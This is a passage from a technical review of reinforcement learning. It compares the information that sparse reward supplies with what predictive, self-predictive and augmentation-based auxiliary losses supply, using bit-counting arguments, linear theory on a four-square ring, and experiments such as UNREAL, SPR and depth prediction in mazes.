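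In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of trainable parameters. As the team had predicted, rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as training the whole model, but in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank additions fell behind once they ran out of capacity. Thinking Machines applies the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, these supply at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, and the team predicts that a low-rank addition could reproduce the result.

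Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Their method places fixed random matrices between the main input and output directions of the model's existing weights, and training adjusts only how much each matrix contributes. With 13 adjustable numbers, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions token by token, reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

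Thirteen 16-bit numbers are 208 bits, or 26 bytes. English and arithmetic could not fit into 26 bytes, so the model must have had nearly everything it needed before reinforcement learning began. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained parameters scores 91.8%, so the gain is either 15 points or fewer than 4, depending on the test setup. The evidence is clearer on harder problems. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. All the tasks were mathematical. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters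 as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The supervised models also learned from solutions they had not generated, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

### Relevant bits and irrelevant ones

Reinforcement learning can improve language models quickly, sometimes within ten training steps, which is hard to explain if reward supplies so few bits. The blogger Beren, who at first accepted Ord's reasoning, offers an explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Pretraining supplies far more bits, but they concern the next token, and most tokens in a solution have little to do with whether it succeeds. The gradients from those tokens are noise for the task. The single bit at the end of an episode is entirely about the task, so reward may have a higher signal-to-noise ratio even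 though it carries far less information.

Beren's best evidence is a comparison that holds the data nearly fixed. A model can be trained to imitate, token by token, the successful solutions it produced during reinforcement learning. If bits per token determined how well a model learns, this should work far better than a policy gradient, but Beren reports that it works worse. Morris and colleagues explain their results similarly. When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the features of its answers that affect the reward keep appearing with high scores, and the other features average out. A model that imitates one written solution cannot tell the two kinds of feature apart, so it has to store both.

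Ord anticipated part of this objection. He grants that whether a task succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little, and that his argument may carry "a lot less weight" than it first appears. But pretraining's advantage is a factor of a million, so much of the information it supplies could be useless without erasing that advantage. Pretraining would teach less per token than the ceiling for reinforcement learning on the longest tasks only if the model ended up with less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters.

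The signal-to-noise argument also assumes that the learner starts out strong, as Beren acknowledges. Reinforcement learning works when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and it could not teach a model language from nothing. Agents that learned Atari games from scratch got all their information from reward. In Beren's view, this explains why they needed so much play and why larger networks helped them so little, since reward supplied too little information to make use of the extra parameters.

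An agent needs enough bits, however relevant each one is. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves this for a linear bandit, a simple task in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and the reward depends on how well the action lines up with a list of unknown numbers. In the version the paper studies, every unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information about those numbers. The theorem doesn't specify where the bits come from, so they could just as well come from observation as from reward.

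Relevance to the current task is also a poor standard for judging a world model. A maze agent that ignored the side passages off its route would have a high signal-to-noise ratio, but it would not know where to go if the exit moved. Some of the bits an agent learns from a predictive loss describe the side passages, while others describe details such as a clock on the wall. The task reward provides no way to tell which of these are useful until the task changes.

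### Richer rewards and learned values

Designers can raise the ceiling by giving partial credit. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Rewarding progress at every step raises the ceiling further. If the maze agent received a small reward for each move that brought it closer to the exit, an episode of 200 moves could supply up to 200 bits. But this reward would no longer be sparse, and the designer would have to know the distances to write it, so the extra information about the maze would come from the designer.

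According to Synced, a group at DeepMind responded to LeCun's cake by drawing one covered in cherries, which stood for many reward signals, and Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley showed it in a 2017 talk on Hindsight Experience Replay. This method treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. If an episode ends by chance in the top left corner of the maze, the agent learns from it as a successful attempt to reach that corner. The agent can then learn a good deal from failures, but the information comes from observing where its moves led. The method turns observations into rewards, and in this respect it resembles a predictive loss more than a sparse reward.

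Value functions get round the one-bit limit without any change to the reward. Many agents train the value $V$ of each state $s$ towards a target calculated from the next state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s').$$

This is called bootstrapping, because the agent learns one estimate from another. Until the maze agent first finds the exit, the values can stay at zero everywhere. After the first success, the square next to the exit gets a value of 1. When the agent next steps onto that square from a neighbour, the neighbour's value moves towards 0.95, and the value of a square one step further back can then move towards 0.90. If the agent ends up taking the shortest routes, a square that is $d$ moves from the exit has the value $0.95^{\,d-1}$, so the value determines the distance.

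Each of these updates depends on which square followed which, so the values come to reflect part of the maze's transition structure. One success can lead to many such updates, including some that use stored moves from failed episodes. But the agent still learns only distances from one exit this way. Two squares at opposite ends of the maze have the same value if they are equally far from the exit, and the values alone do not record which move leads from one square to another. LeCun's 2017 slides accordingly list predicting a value function as insufficient for training a large network.

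For similar reasons, Thinking Machines says its proof of one bit per episode applies to policy gradients and may not extend to other kinds of reinforcement learning. It gives the example of agents that learn more from each episode by learning to predict their observations. These agents use an auxiliary or model-learning loss, so the example supports the idea that prediction is a richer source of information than reward.

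### What a ceiling can rule out

Counting bits can show that reward did not specify a structure in a network. A million pass-or-fail episodes provide at most a million bits through reward, so if a network trained on them contains something that takes a billion bits to describe, nearly all of the description came from elsewhere, such as the observations, the architecture or earlier training. The clearest case is language models. Pretraining on $10^{13}$ tokens at 3 bits each provides more than five million times as much information as all the outcomes in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, so reward cannot have supplied most of such a model's information about the world.

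The ceiling rules out much less in small environments. A complete table of the maze's transitions has 188 entries, one for each combination of 47 squares and four moves. Naming one square out of 47 takes 5.6 bits, so the table needs about 1,040 bits. At half a bit per episode, the agent would need at least 2,000 episodes to receive that much information from reward. If the network already treats the squares as positions on a grid, it only needs to learn whether each move is blocked. That takes at most 188 bits, which fewer than 400 episodes could supply. Prediction would be far quicker, since the agent probably tries most of the 188 combinations in the 1,700 moves before it first finds the exit. But training for a few thousand episodes is not unusual, so by this count reward could also have supplied enough information.

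The same is true of board games. ELF OpenGo, an open version of AlphaZero, played 20 million games against itself, according to LeCun's 2019 slides. The results could carry up to 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, while the rules of Go fit on a page. Information theory therefore supports the claim that sparse reward carries too little information to build a world model in only two cases: when agents hardly ever succeed, and when the world is very large compared with the number of episodes.

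An upper limit on information also doesn't show how much a network learned from an auxiliary loss. Most of the millions of bits in each frame may be noise, and the network may fail to learn the rest. Ord notes more generally that a higher limit for one method does not guarantee that a model learns more from it.

### Reward and gradient compared in one task

A direct comparison would train the same network on the same task twice, once with a signal that carries little information and once with a signal that carries much more. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, comes close. One network, the speaker, receives examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and sends eight symbols to a second network, the executor. The executor receives only the symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule. In one version, the speaker learns from a score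 for the executor's output. In the other, it learns from the executor's error gradient, which passes back through the symbols and indicates how they should change.

This is only partly a controlled test of scalar feedback. The networks, rules and number of training steps are the same, but the reward-trained speaker has a lower learning rate, tries four messages per episode and has a penalty that keeps its choices varied. The score is not sparse, because it gives partial credit for each correct cell. The test also compares reward with a gradient from the task error itself, not from an auxiliary loss.

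Given those limits, the experiment shows that an agent can learn far less than its rewards could teach. In a version with 239 kinds of rule, the reward-trained speaker's messages identified the rule 9% of the time, and the gradient-trained speaker's 42%. Giving every rule its own name takes only about 1,900 bits, and the reward-trained speaker received about 2.5 million scores, so a shortage of bits for naming can't explain the gap. Neither doubling the length of the messages nor quadrupling the number of symbols closed it. In other runs, the speaker came to send nearly the same message for every rule. The executor then learned to ignore the messages, so changing them could no longer improve the speaker's score.

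Capone also tested an auxiliary loss, which bears more closely on world models. When the speaker learned everything from the task, the executor solved 1.7% of new three-step rules under reward and 7.7% under the full gradient, with two runs of each. Capone then trained the speaker's visual layers separately with a contrastive loss on the examples, using no answers or rule labels, and froze those layers. Success rose to 15.8% under reward and 19.1% under the gradient. A separate training signal for perception thus raised success more than switching from reward to the full gradient did.

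## Mathematical analysis: which features each loss makes a network learn

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much a network can learn from reward, but it doesn't show what the network learns. Several groups have studied this by simplifying the network until they can solve its training exactly. Usually, they replace the encoder with a table $\Phi$ that lists $k$ numbers, the features, for each state. Values and predictions are weighted sums of these features. The policy stays fixed, so a transition matrix $P$ describes how the agent moves between states by giving the probability of each one-step transition.

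### A walk on a ring

A small example makes the results easier to follow. Four squares form a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability 1/2 and moves to each neighbouring square with probability 1/4:

$$P = \frac14 \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&1\\ 1&2&1&0\\ 0&1&2&1\\ 1&0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A feature assigns a number to every square. For certain features, the eigenvectors of $P$, the expected number after one step is the present number times a constant $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The ring has four of them:

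| Feature | Squares 1, 2, 3, 4 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| First position feature | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1/2 |
| Second position feature | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1/2 |
| Odd-even | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The two position features work like map coordinates and together identify the square. The odd-even feature has an eigenvalue of 0 because, wherever the agent starts, it is equally likely to be on an odd or an even square one step later.

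### Value learning when the reward is zero

Until an agent finds its first reward, the correct value of every state is zero. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how a value estimate gets there under temporal-difference (TD) learning, the usual name for training values by bootstrapping. If the agent stores its values in a table and starts from a random estimate $V_0$, then after training time $t$ the estimate is

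$$V_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\, V_0 ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The part of $V_0$ that lies along an eigenvector shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. On the ring, with $\gamma = 0.95$, 61% of the constant part is left at $t = 10$, along with 0.5% of the position part and less than 0.005% of the odd-even part. Lyle and Rowland conclude that TD learning picks up some transition structure even when there is no reward at all. Monte Carlo learning, which trains on complete returns and does not bootstrap, picks up none because every part shrinks at the same rate.

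This structure is not much use to an agent, since it sits in an estimate that is itself disappearing. The situation is worse when the features are learned too. If the value estimate is $V = \Phi w$, with $w$ a list of weights, and $R$ lists the expected reward in each state, the features change at a rate proportional to

$$(R + \gamma P \Phi w - \Phi w)\, w^\top .$$

With $R = 0$, the network can fit its target by setting $w$ close to zero. The features then almost stop changing, because $w$ multiplies every update to them. Lyle and Rowland also analysed a network with a very large number of value outputs, whose weights are random and fixed. This network can't fit the target by shrinking those weights, so its features shrink to zero in every state.

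Their remedy is to train each extra output to predict the value function of a randomly generated reward. The targets are then no longer zero, so the features do not collapse. The random rewards contain no information about the task, but predicting their future totals requires information about where the agent goes next. Lyle and Rowland added this auxiliary loss to Double DQN, a standard value-learning agent, and tested it on five Atari games and a version of Pong with fewer rewards. The resulting agent generally did well where reward was sparse, most notably in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely score. The loss also unexpectedly helped in games with frequent rewards, though learning was unstable in Seaquest.

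### Capacity loss

A network that spends a long time fitting zero may also become worse at learning anything else. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measured this in two ways in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*. They took copies of an agent's network from different points in training, trained each copy to imitate a random network, and measured the error left after a fixed amount of training. A larger error means that the copy is less able to learn. They also estimated feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary, by putting the features of $n$ states into a matrix, dividing by $\sqrt n$ and counting the singular values above 0.01. A feature rank of zero means that the features are close to zero in every state.

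In most of the games they tested, agents became modestly worse at fitting new targets as training went on. Among the few games they examined closely, feature rank fell consistently only in those with sparse rewards. An agent called Rainbow, however, lost rank in most of the 57 Atari games after early training. As the 2021 analysis would suggest, the worst collapses occurred in QR-DQN, an agent with many value outputs that all have to fit zero when there is no reward. In the sparse version of Pong, one agent's features collapsed early, and it learned the game only after they had recovered. A high feature rank did not guarantee progress, but agents with a low one scored less than half the human average in the hard games.

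Lyle and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse directly with InFeR, a method that adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to keep producing scaled-up versions of their initial values. InFeR greatly improved both Rainbow and Double DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Without it, Double DQN, which explored only by making occasional random moves, had scored zero in the game throughout training.

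InFeR's targets come from the network's own random starting weights, so predicting them does not teach the agent how the game works. If such a loss can rescue a sparse-reward agent, some of the benefit of predictive losses may also come from keeping the network able to learn, and a higher score is not enough to show that a predictive loss built a world model. Giving Rainbow the outputs of a separate random network did not help, so InFeR's benefit did not come just from having random features available. InFeR also slowed learning in some games, such as Asteroids, but a wider network reduced or removed most of that slowdown.

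### Why self-prediction need not collapse

Although a constant encoder makes the self-prediction error zero, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how training can avoid this collapse. Their loss, for a state $x$ followed by a state $y$, is

$$\lVert M^\top \phi(x) - \text{sg}(\phi(y)) \rVert^2 ,$$

where the matrix $M$ predicts the next features and "sg" marks the stop-gradient. They assume that $M$ learns much faster than the encoder, so that it is always the best predictor for the current features. In the limit of very small updates, they prove that

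$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\Phi^\top \Phi\right) = 0 .$$

The entries of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ are the squared lengths of the features and the overlaps between them, so neither can change. The proof uses the fact that once $M$ is the optimal least-squares fit, the remaining errors are orthogonal to every current feature, because otherwise a better $M$ would exist. The stop-gradient makes the encoder's update depend only on these errors, so each update is also orthogonal to the existing features. The features can therefore rotate together but cannot shrink or merge. The constant encoder is still a perfect solution, but training that starts with varied features never moves towards it.

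Tang and colleagues checked this on 100 randomly generated environments, with two features that began at right angles. When they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor, the features became more alike. Even the correct version partly collapsed unless the updates were very small.

Ni and colleagues extended the proof to predictors that take the agent's action as input, encoders that take a short history, and targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The proof still covers only linear models with no reward loss, but they also measured rank in neural networks. On simulated robots, the rank of the 50 learned features collapsed without a stop-gradient and stayed much higher with one. In 20 grid-world tasks that reward only success, the features kept their rank when the targets came from a slowly updated copy but lost some of it with an ordinary stop-gradient, a difference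 the theory does not predict. An agent with no auxiliary loss also lost rank, as expected under sparse reward.

### Which features self-prediction keeps

Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee useful features. To find out which ones self-prediction learns, Tang and colleagues add three assumptions: the agent visits all states equally often, the features start at right angles with length 1, and $P$ is symmetric, so a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse. Training then never decreases the quantity

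$$f(\Phi) = \operatorname{Tr}\left[(\Phi^\top P \Phi)^\top (\Phi^\top P \Phi)\right].$$

If the features are eigenvectors, $f$ is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. It is therefore largest when the $k$ features are the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

The ring meets these assumptions. With three features, the best choice is the constant and the two position features, which gives $f = 1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1.5$. Swapping a position feature for the odd-even feature would lower $f$ to 1.25, so self-prediction drops odd-even. (Training may produce mixtures of the three chosen features, but these span the same space.) The constant feature takes up one of the places in every environment because, as *R2R2* (2026) notes, a transition matrix always has 1 as an eigenvalue. The agent learns the two position features and the fitted predictor $M = \Phi^\top P\Phi$,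 which is a small transition model of the walk, without ever seeing a reward.

Now suppose that each step on an even square earns 1 and each step on an odd square earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, even squares have a value of 10.5 and odd squares 9.5. The best estimate from a weighted sum of the three features is 10 for every square, because self-prediction has dropped the one feature this task needs. Prediction can teach a network features when reward is absent, but the environment's dynamics determine which features it learns, regardless of the task.

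A deep network could still recover the odd-even feature in this case. The three features identify each square, and the odd-even feature equals the first position feature squared minus the second squared, which a nonlinear value function could learn. In other cases, the missing information cannot be recovered from the features. Suppose a lamp beside the ring turns red or green at random at every step, and the reward depends on its current colour. The colour does not help to predict the next state, so it has an eigenvalue of 0, and the three features contain no information about it. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) describes an easy fix for linear models, which is to add the reward to the features, but an agent can do this only after it has found some reward.

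Training may also fail to reach the best features. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states and one feature in which training gets stuck at a point that is not an eigenvector. When $P$ is not symmetric, $f$ can fall during training, and in one three-state example $f$ barely improves. For such cases, they propose adding a second set of features that predicts backwards in time. Training with both losses approximates $P$ by its singular vectors, which do not require $P$ to be symmetric.

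### Predicting the effect of each action

The loss in this analysis averages over the agent's actions, whereas most practical agents predict what follows from a particular action. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a loss with a separate predictor for each action. They assume that the agent picks its actions uniformly at random and that all actions have symmetric transition matrices with the same eigenvectors. Averaging over actions first ranks each eigenvector by the square of its mean eigenvalue, whereas separate predictors rank it by the mean of its squared eigenvalues. The two scores differ by the variance of the eigenvalue across actions:

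$$\text{mean}(\lambda_a^2) = \left(\text{mean}\,\lambda_a\right)^2 + \text{var}(\lambda_a).$$

Separate predictors therefore favour features on which the actions have different effects. On the ring, this reverses the result. The lazy walk is the same as choosing at random between two actions, "stay" and "move to a random neighbour". Staying leaves every feature unchanged, so all its eigenvalues are 1. Moving always switches between odd and even squares, so the odd-even feature has an eigenvalue of −1. Each position feature has an eigenvalue of 0 under this action. Averaged over the two actions, the squared eigenvalue is 1 for odd-even and 1/2 for each position feature. With three features, the agent now keeps the constant, odd-even and only one direction of position. Giving the predictor the agent's action as an input changes which features the agent keeps, even though the environment and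 the agent's behaviour are the same as before.

The theory does not cover more ordinary actions such as "one square clockwise", which is not symmetric because taking the action again does not undo the move. In experiments with grid worlds and simple control tasks, Khetarpal and colleagues found that separate predictors did better overall. Their workshop version (2024) is more cautious, reporting that the two losses either perform very similarly across many tasks or differ depending on the task.

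### Self-prediction or reconstruction

*When does Self-Prediction help* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compared self-prediction with a loss for predicting the next observation, which it calls observation reconstruction. In its linear model, self-prediction tends towards the top eigenvectors of $P$ and reconstruction towards its top singular vectors, the directions that give the best compressed copy of the matrix. The two sets are the same when $P$ is symmetric, so on the ring reconstruction also drops odd-even. Earlier work had shown that when they differ, the singular vectors are the best choice if nothing is known about the reward. Reconstruction should therefore be better when the auxiliary loss alone trains the encoder.

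The comparison changes when value learning also trains the encoder. Any set of eigenvectors is a stationary point of self-prediction, though most are unstable. If the reward is a combination of a few eigenvectors, features that include them can satisfy both losses exactly. On the ring, these features could be the constant, the odd-even feature and one position feature. Voelcker and colleagues do not prove that training will settle on such features. They argue that reconstruction pulls the encoder only towards the top singular vectors, so if the task needs other features, the combined loss leads to a compromise that leaves errors in the value function.

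They tested these predictions with neural networks on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using 30 runs per condition. When value learning also trained the encoder, self-prediction did better than reconstruction in three of the five games. When the auxiliary loss trained the encoder alone, reconstruction did clearly better, and self-prediction sometimes learned nothing relevant. The exception was Seaquest, the game with the sparsest reward. There, reconstruction worked much better alone than combined with value learning, and it matched self-prediction combined with value learning.

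Ni and colleagues likewise found that predicting observations gave the highest returns in their sparse-reward grid worlds, followed by self-prediction and then by no auxiliary loss. They attribute this order to clean observations and predictable transitions, and distractors can reverse it. The linear theory suggests that rare reward also contributes. When reward is rare, value learning adds little to the features, so they depend almost entirely on the auxiliary loss, and reconstruction should have the advantage in that case.

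Contrastive losses may produce similar features. According to *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one term of a spectral contrastive loss is equivalent to predicting the next state's features if transitions are deterministic and the features are suitably normalised.

### From linear models to deep networks

Some of the theory carries over to deep networks. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) modifies Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. It replaces reconstruction with self-prediction and gives the predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder, as the proof against collapse recommends. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with sparse rewards, it scored 16.2% and the original Dreamer scored 14.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its score fell to 3.2% without the self-prediction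 loss, and to 12.7% when the gradient from the reward predictor could not reach the rest of the model. In this agent, self-prediction therefore contributed far more than the reward predictor's gradient.

In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023), a predictive loss helped a navigating agent learn faster and kept its features for different states further apart. The benefit vanished as the transitions became more random. We would expect this from the linear theory, because randomness tends to push eigenvalues towards zero and leaves less to predict.

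Other predictions have failed. In the linear model, mixing the observations with an invertible matrix does not change what self-prediction can learn. But when Voelcker and colleagues scrambled the MinAtar images in a similar way, every agent performed much worse, although self-prediction recovered more of its performance than the alternatives in two games. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the value network retain information when the reward is uninformative. There is no proof that a deep network trained jointly on reward and prediction converges to any particular set of features.

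The assumption of a fixed policy matters most for the origin of world models, because a learning agent changes its own transition matrix. If the agent on the ring stays put with probability $s$ and otherwise moves to a random neighbour, the position features have eigenvalue $s$ and the odd-even feature has eigenvalue $2s-1$. When $s$ is below 1/3, the odd-even eigenvalue is larger in absolute value, so even the loss that ignores actions ranks odd-even above position. A reward that teaches the agent to keep moving would therefore change which features self-prediction learns, even if a stop-gradient kept the reward gradient out of the encoder.

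## Experiments that add a predictive loss to a reward-trained agent

The linear theory assumes a fixed policy, so it does not cover agents that learn from reward and prediction at the same time. Experimenters study this case by training one agent on reward alone and a similar agent on reward plus an auxiliary loss, then comparing their scores. In most of these experiments, gradients from both losses update the encoder.

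### How UNREAL works

The best-known example is UNREAL, which Jaderberg and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2016. They started from A3C, an agent that learns a policy and a value function from reward while many copies play in parallel. A3C's encoder passes its features to an LSTM, a layer that gives the agent memory across steps. UNREAL adds three training tasks that share the encoder: pixel control, reward prediction and value replay.

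Pixel control lays a 20 by 20 grid over the central 80 by 80 pixels of the image. Each of the 400 cells has an invented reward of its own, the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. For each cell $c$ and action $a$, the network learns a value $Q^{(c)}(s,a)$. This estimates how much the cell will change in future if the agent takes $a$ and then acts to change that cell as much as possible. The network learns these values by Q-learning, which reduces the error

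$$\mathcal{L}^{(c)} = \left(r^{(c)}_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r^{(c)}_{t+n} + \gamma^{n}\max_{a'}Q^{(c)}(s_{t+n},a') - Q^{(c)}(s_t,a_t)\right)^2 .$$

The agent never acts on these values, which serve only to train the features that its real policy uses.

For reward prediction, the network sees three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. When reward is sparse, a network that always answered "zero" would nearly always be right, so half of the training examples end in a reward. Value replay repeats A3C's value training on experience stored from the last 2,000 steps. The combined loss is

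$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNREAL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c \mathcal{L}^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}} .$$

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game in which the agent gathers fruit, finds its way through mazes or tags opponents. A3C averaged 54% of an expert human's score and UNREAL averaged 87%. The median rose from 45% to 92%, so the paper's claim that mean performance more than doubled is true only of the median. UNREAL reached A3C's best score about ten times faster on average. It also beat A3C on 57 Atari games, with a mean of 880% of the human score and a median of 250%. These figures come from the best three runs in a search over settings, but UNREAL was less sensitive to the settings than A3C.

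### Why UNREAL is weak evidence about prediction

UNREAL's pixel-control task is reinforcement learning on invented rewards, though later papers often cite UNREAL as an agent that learns by predicting its observations. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists it among methods that train agents to predict such things as pixels, rewards and future observations. The values learned in pixel control are predictions of a kind, and accurate ones require features that reflect how actions change the view. But these values estimate only how much a patch of the screen will change, not what it will show.

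Reward prediction and value replay depend on the task reward, so until the agent finds its first reward, reward prediction has no rewarding examples to learn from and value replay has only zero rewards. Of the three tasks, only pixel control teaches the agent about its surroundings before the first reward. UNREAL shows that extra training signals can help a great deal, but most of those signals were not predictions of observations.

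In the same paper, Jaderberg and colleagues also tested more conventional losses on three maze levels, retuning the settings for each loss. Pixel control worked best, followed by predicting the immediate change in pixels and then by reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C alone. They suggest that it made the network use its features to represent irrelevant parts of the image, because objects that give reward are rarely in view. This fits the linear analysis, in which reconstruction and value learning can pull the encoder towards different features.

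### Depth and position in mazes

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, tested auxiliary losses related to a maze's layout. Their agents moved through 3D mazes, earning 10 points for reaching a goal and 1 or 2 points for each piece of fruit. After reaching the goal, an agent reappeared somewhere else and had to find the goal again. The goal stayed in one place throughout training in some mazes and moved between episodes in others.

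One loss trained the agent to estimate depth, the distance to whatever it could see. The simulator supplied the correct answers as a coarse map of 4 by 16 points, each in one of eight distance bands. Another trained it to recognise when it had returned to a place visited earlier in the episode, which robotics researchers call loop closure. Depth describes the current view and loop closure relates the current position to past ones, so neither loss concerns the future.

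The table gives the area under each agent's learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final score. All agents have the same two-layer memory and inputs. The reward-prediction task is the one from UNREAL.

| Maze | No auxiliary loss | Reward prediction | Depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped, moving goal | 143.3 | 128.2 | 203.5 |
| Small, fixed goal | 60.1 | 86.9 | 104.3 |
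| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 100.6 | 157.6 |
| Small, moving goal | 45.5 | 54.4 | 71.1 |
| Large, moving goal | 37.0 | 68.3 | 82.1 |

Depth prediction increased the area by between 42% and 163%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the agents in the first two columns trained on clipped rewards, which made a goal worth no more than an apple. But the agent with no auxiliary loss did even worse without clipping. Adding loop closure prediction to an agent that already predicted depth at two points in its network increased the area by only 1% to 5%.

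Mirowski and colleagues also gave some agents the depth map as an input. These agents did worse than agents that predicted depth, so the benefit probably came from how the loss trained the network and not from the depth information.

The team trained a linear probe to read each agent's position from its memory layer, without letting the probe's gradient change the agent. In the small maze with a moving goal, the probe was right 85.5% of the time for the agent that predicted depth and 51.1% for a simpler agent trained on reward alone. In the I-shaped maze, it was right 87.8% of the time for the simpler agent and only 62.3% for the depth agent. The depth agent still scored higher there, so a better score does not always come with a more accurate position readout. Opposite arms of the I-shaped maze look almost the same and require the same moves, so an efficient policy may not need to distinguish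 them.

The depth agent makes about twice as many gradient updates per frame, so it might just be learning more from the same experience. Mirowski and colleagues checked this by training the simpler agent for twice as long in the large maze with a moving goal. Its average score rose from 57 to 90, still below the 103 that the depth agent had reached in half the time. The probe's accuracy on the simpler agent rose from 33% to about 65%, compared with 72% for the depth agent after half as much training. So reward alone did teach the simpler agent to encode its position, but more slowly. The two agents also differ in their inputs and memory, so depth prediction may not explain the whole gap.

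### Predicting future features

Later agents predicted the features of future observations instead of properties of the current one. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced PBL, a method for agents that learn many tasks at once. PBL trains an agent to predict the features of future observations from its history, and to predict in the reverse direction. On DMLab-30, a set of tasks in the same 3D environment as Mirowski's mazes, it beat the best earlier method for training features and improved performance on nearly every task. The paper leaves the question of what the predictive features encode to later work.

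Predictive losses should help most when experience is short. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, tested this on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of play in each, or about two hours. Their method, SPR, adds self-prediction to a version of Rainbow, which learns action values from reward. The agent applies a transition model $h$ repeatedly, using the actions it really took, to predict its features up to five steps ahead:

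$$\hat z_{t+k} = h(\hat z_{t+k-1},\, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad \hat z_t = \phi(o_t), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 5 .$$

The loss compares the direction of each predicted feature vector with that of the features the encoder later produces, after both pass through small extra layers. A stop-gradient prevents the loss from updating the encoder through the targets. When training also uses image augmentation (randomly shifting the images and altering their colours), the loss also pushes the features to match across differently altered images.

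SPR with augmentation reached a median score of 0.415, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert. This was 55% above the previous best agent, DrQ, and SPR beat DrQ on 23 of the 26 games.

SPR contains a trained transition model by design, but the agent chooses its actions from the encoder's features without using that model. (EfficientZero, by contrast, combines a similar loss with a model that the agent uses to plan.) SPR's higher scores therefore show that training $h$ improved the features, not that the policy computes the effects of its actions.

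### Image augmentation without prediction

DrQ, the agent that SPR overtook, has no predictive loss. It averages its value estimates over two randomly shifted copies of each image. RAD, a similar method, trains on randomly cropped or shifted images. Augmentation makes the encoder less sensitive to small image shifts, which do not change an action's value, but it adds no information about what the action will do.

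Augmentation produced gains that researchers had credited to auxiliary losses. CURL, an earlier method, trains its encoder to match two random crops of the same image and distinguish them from crops of other images. It does this either alongside reward learning or with the reward gradient blocked. Schwarzer and colleagues say RAD's results suggest that most of CURL's benefit comes from the cropping rather than the contrastive loss. On this benchmark, SPR without augmentation scored about as well as DrQ, which uses augmentation without a predictive loss.

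Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, compared many auxiliary losses with augmentation alone, using the same data and the same amount of augmentation. Each loss trained the agent to match two altered versions of an image, reconstruct the image, detect whether it had been rotated, or predict some combination of the next features, the action and the reward. They tested the methods in several sets of environments, including a real robot. No single loss meaningfully improved on augmentation alone, and no method was best everywhere.

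The team then searched automatically for the best weights for a combination of losses, scoring each combination by how much reward the trained agents earned. Designers normally make this selection by hand, comparing reward across training runs. Even the combinations the search found did not meaningfully beat well-designed augmentation.

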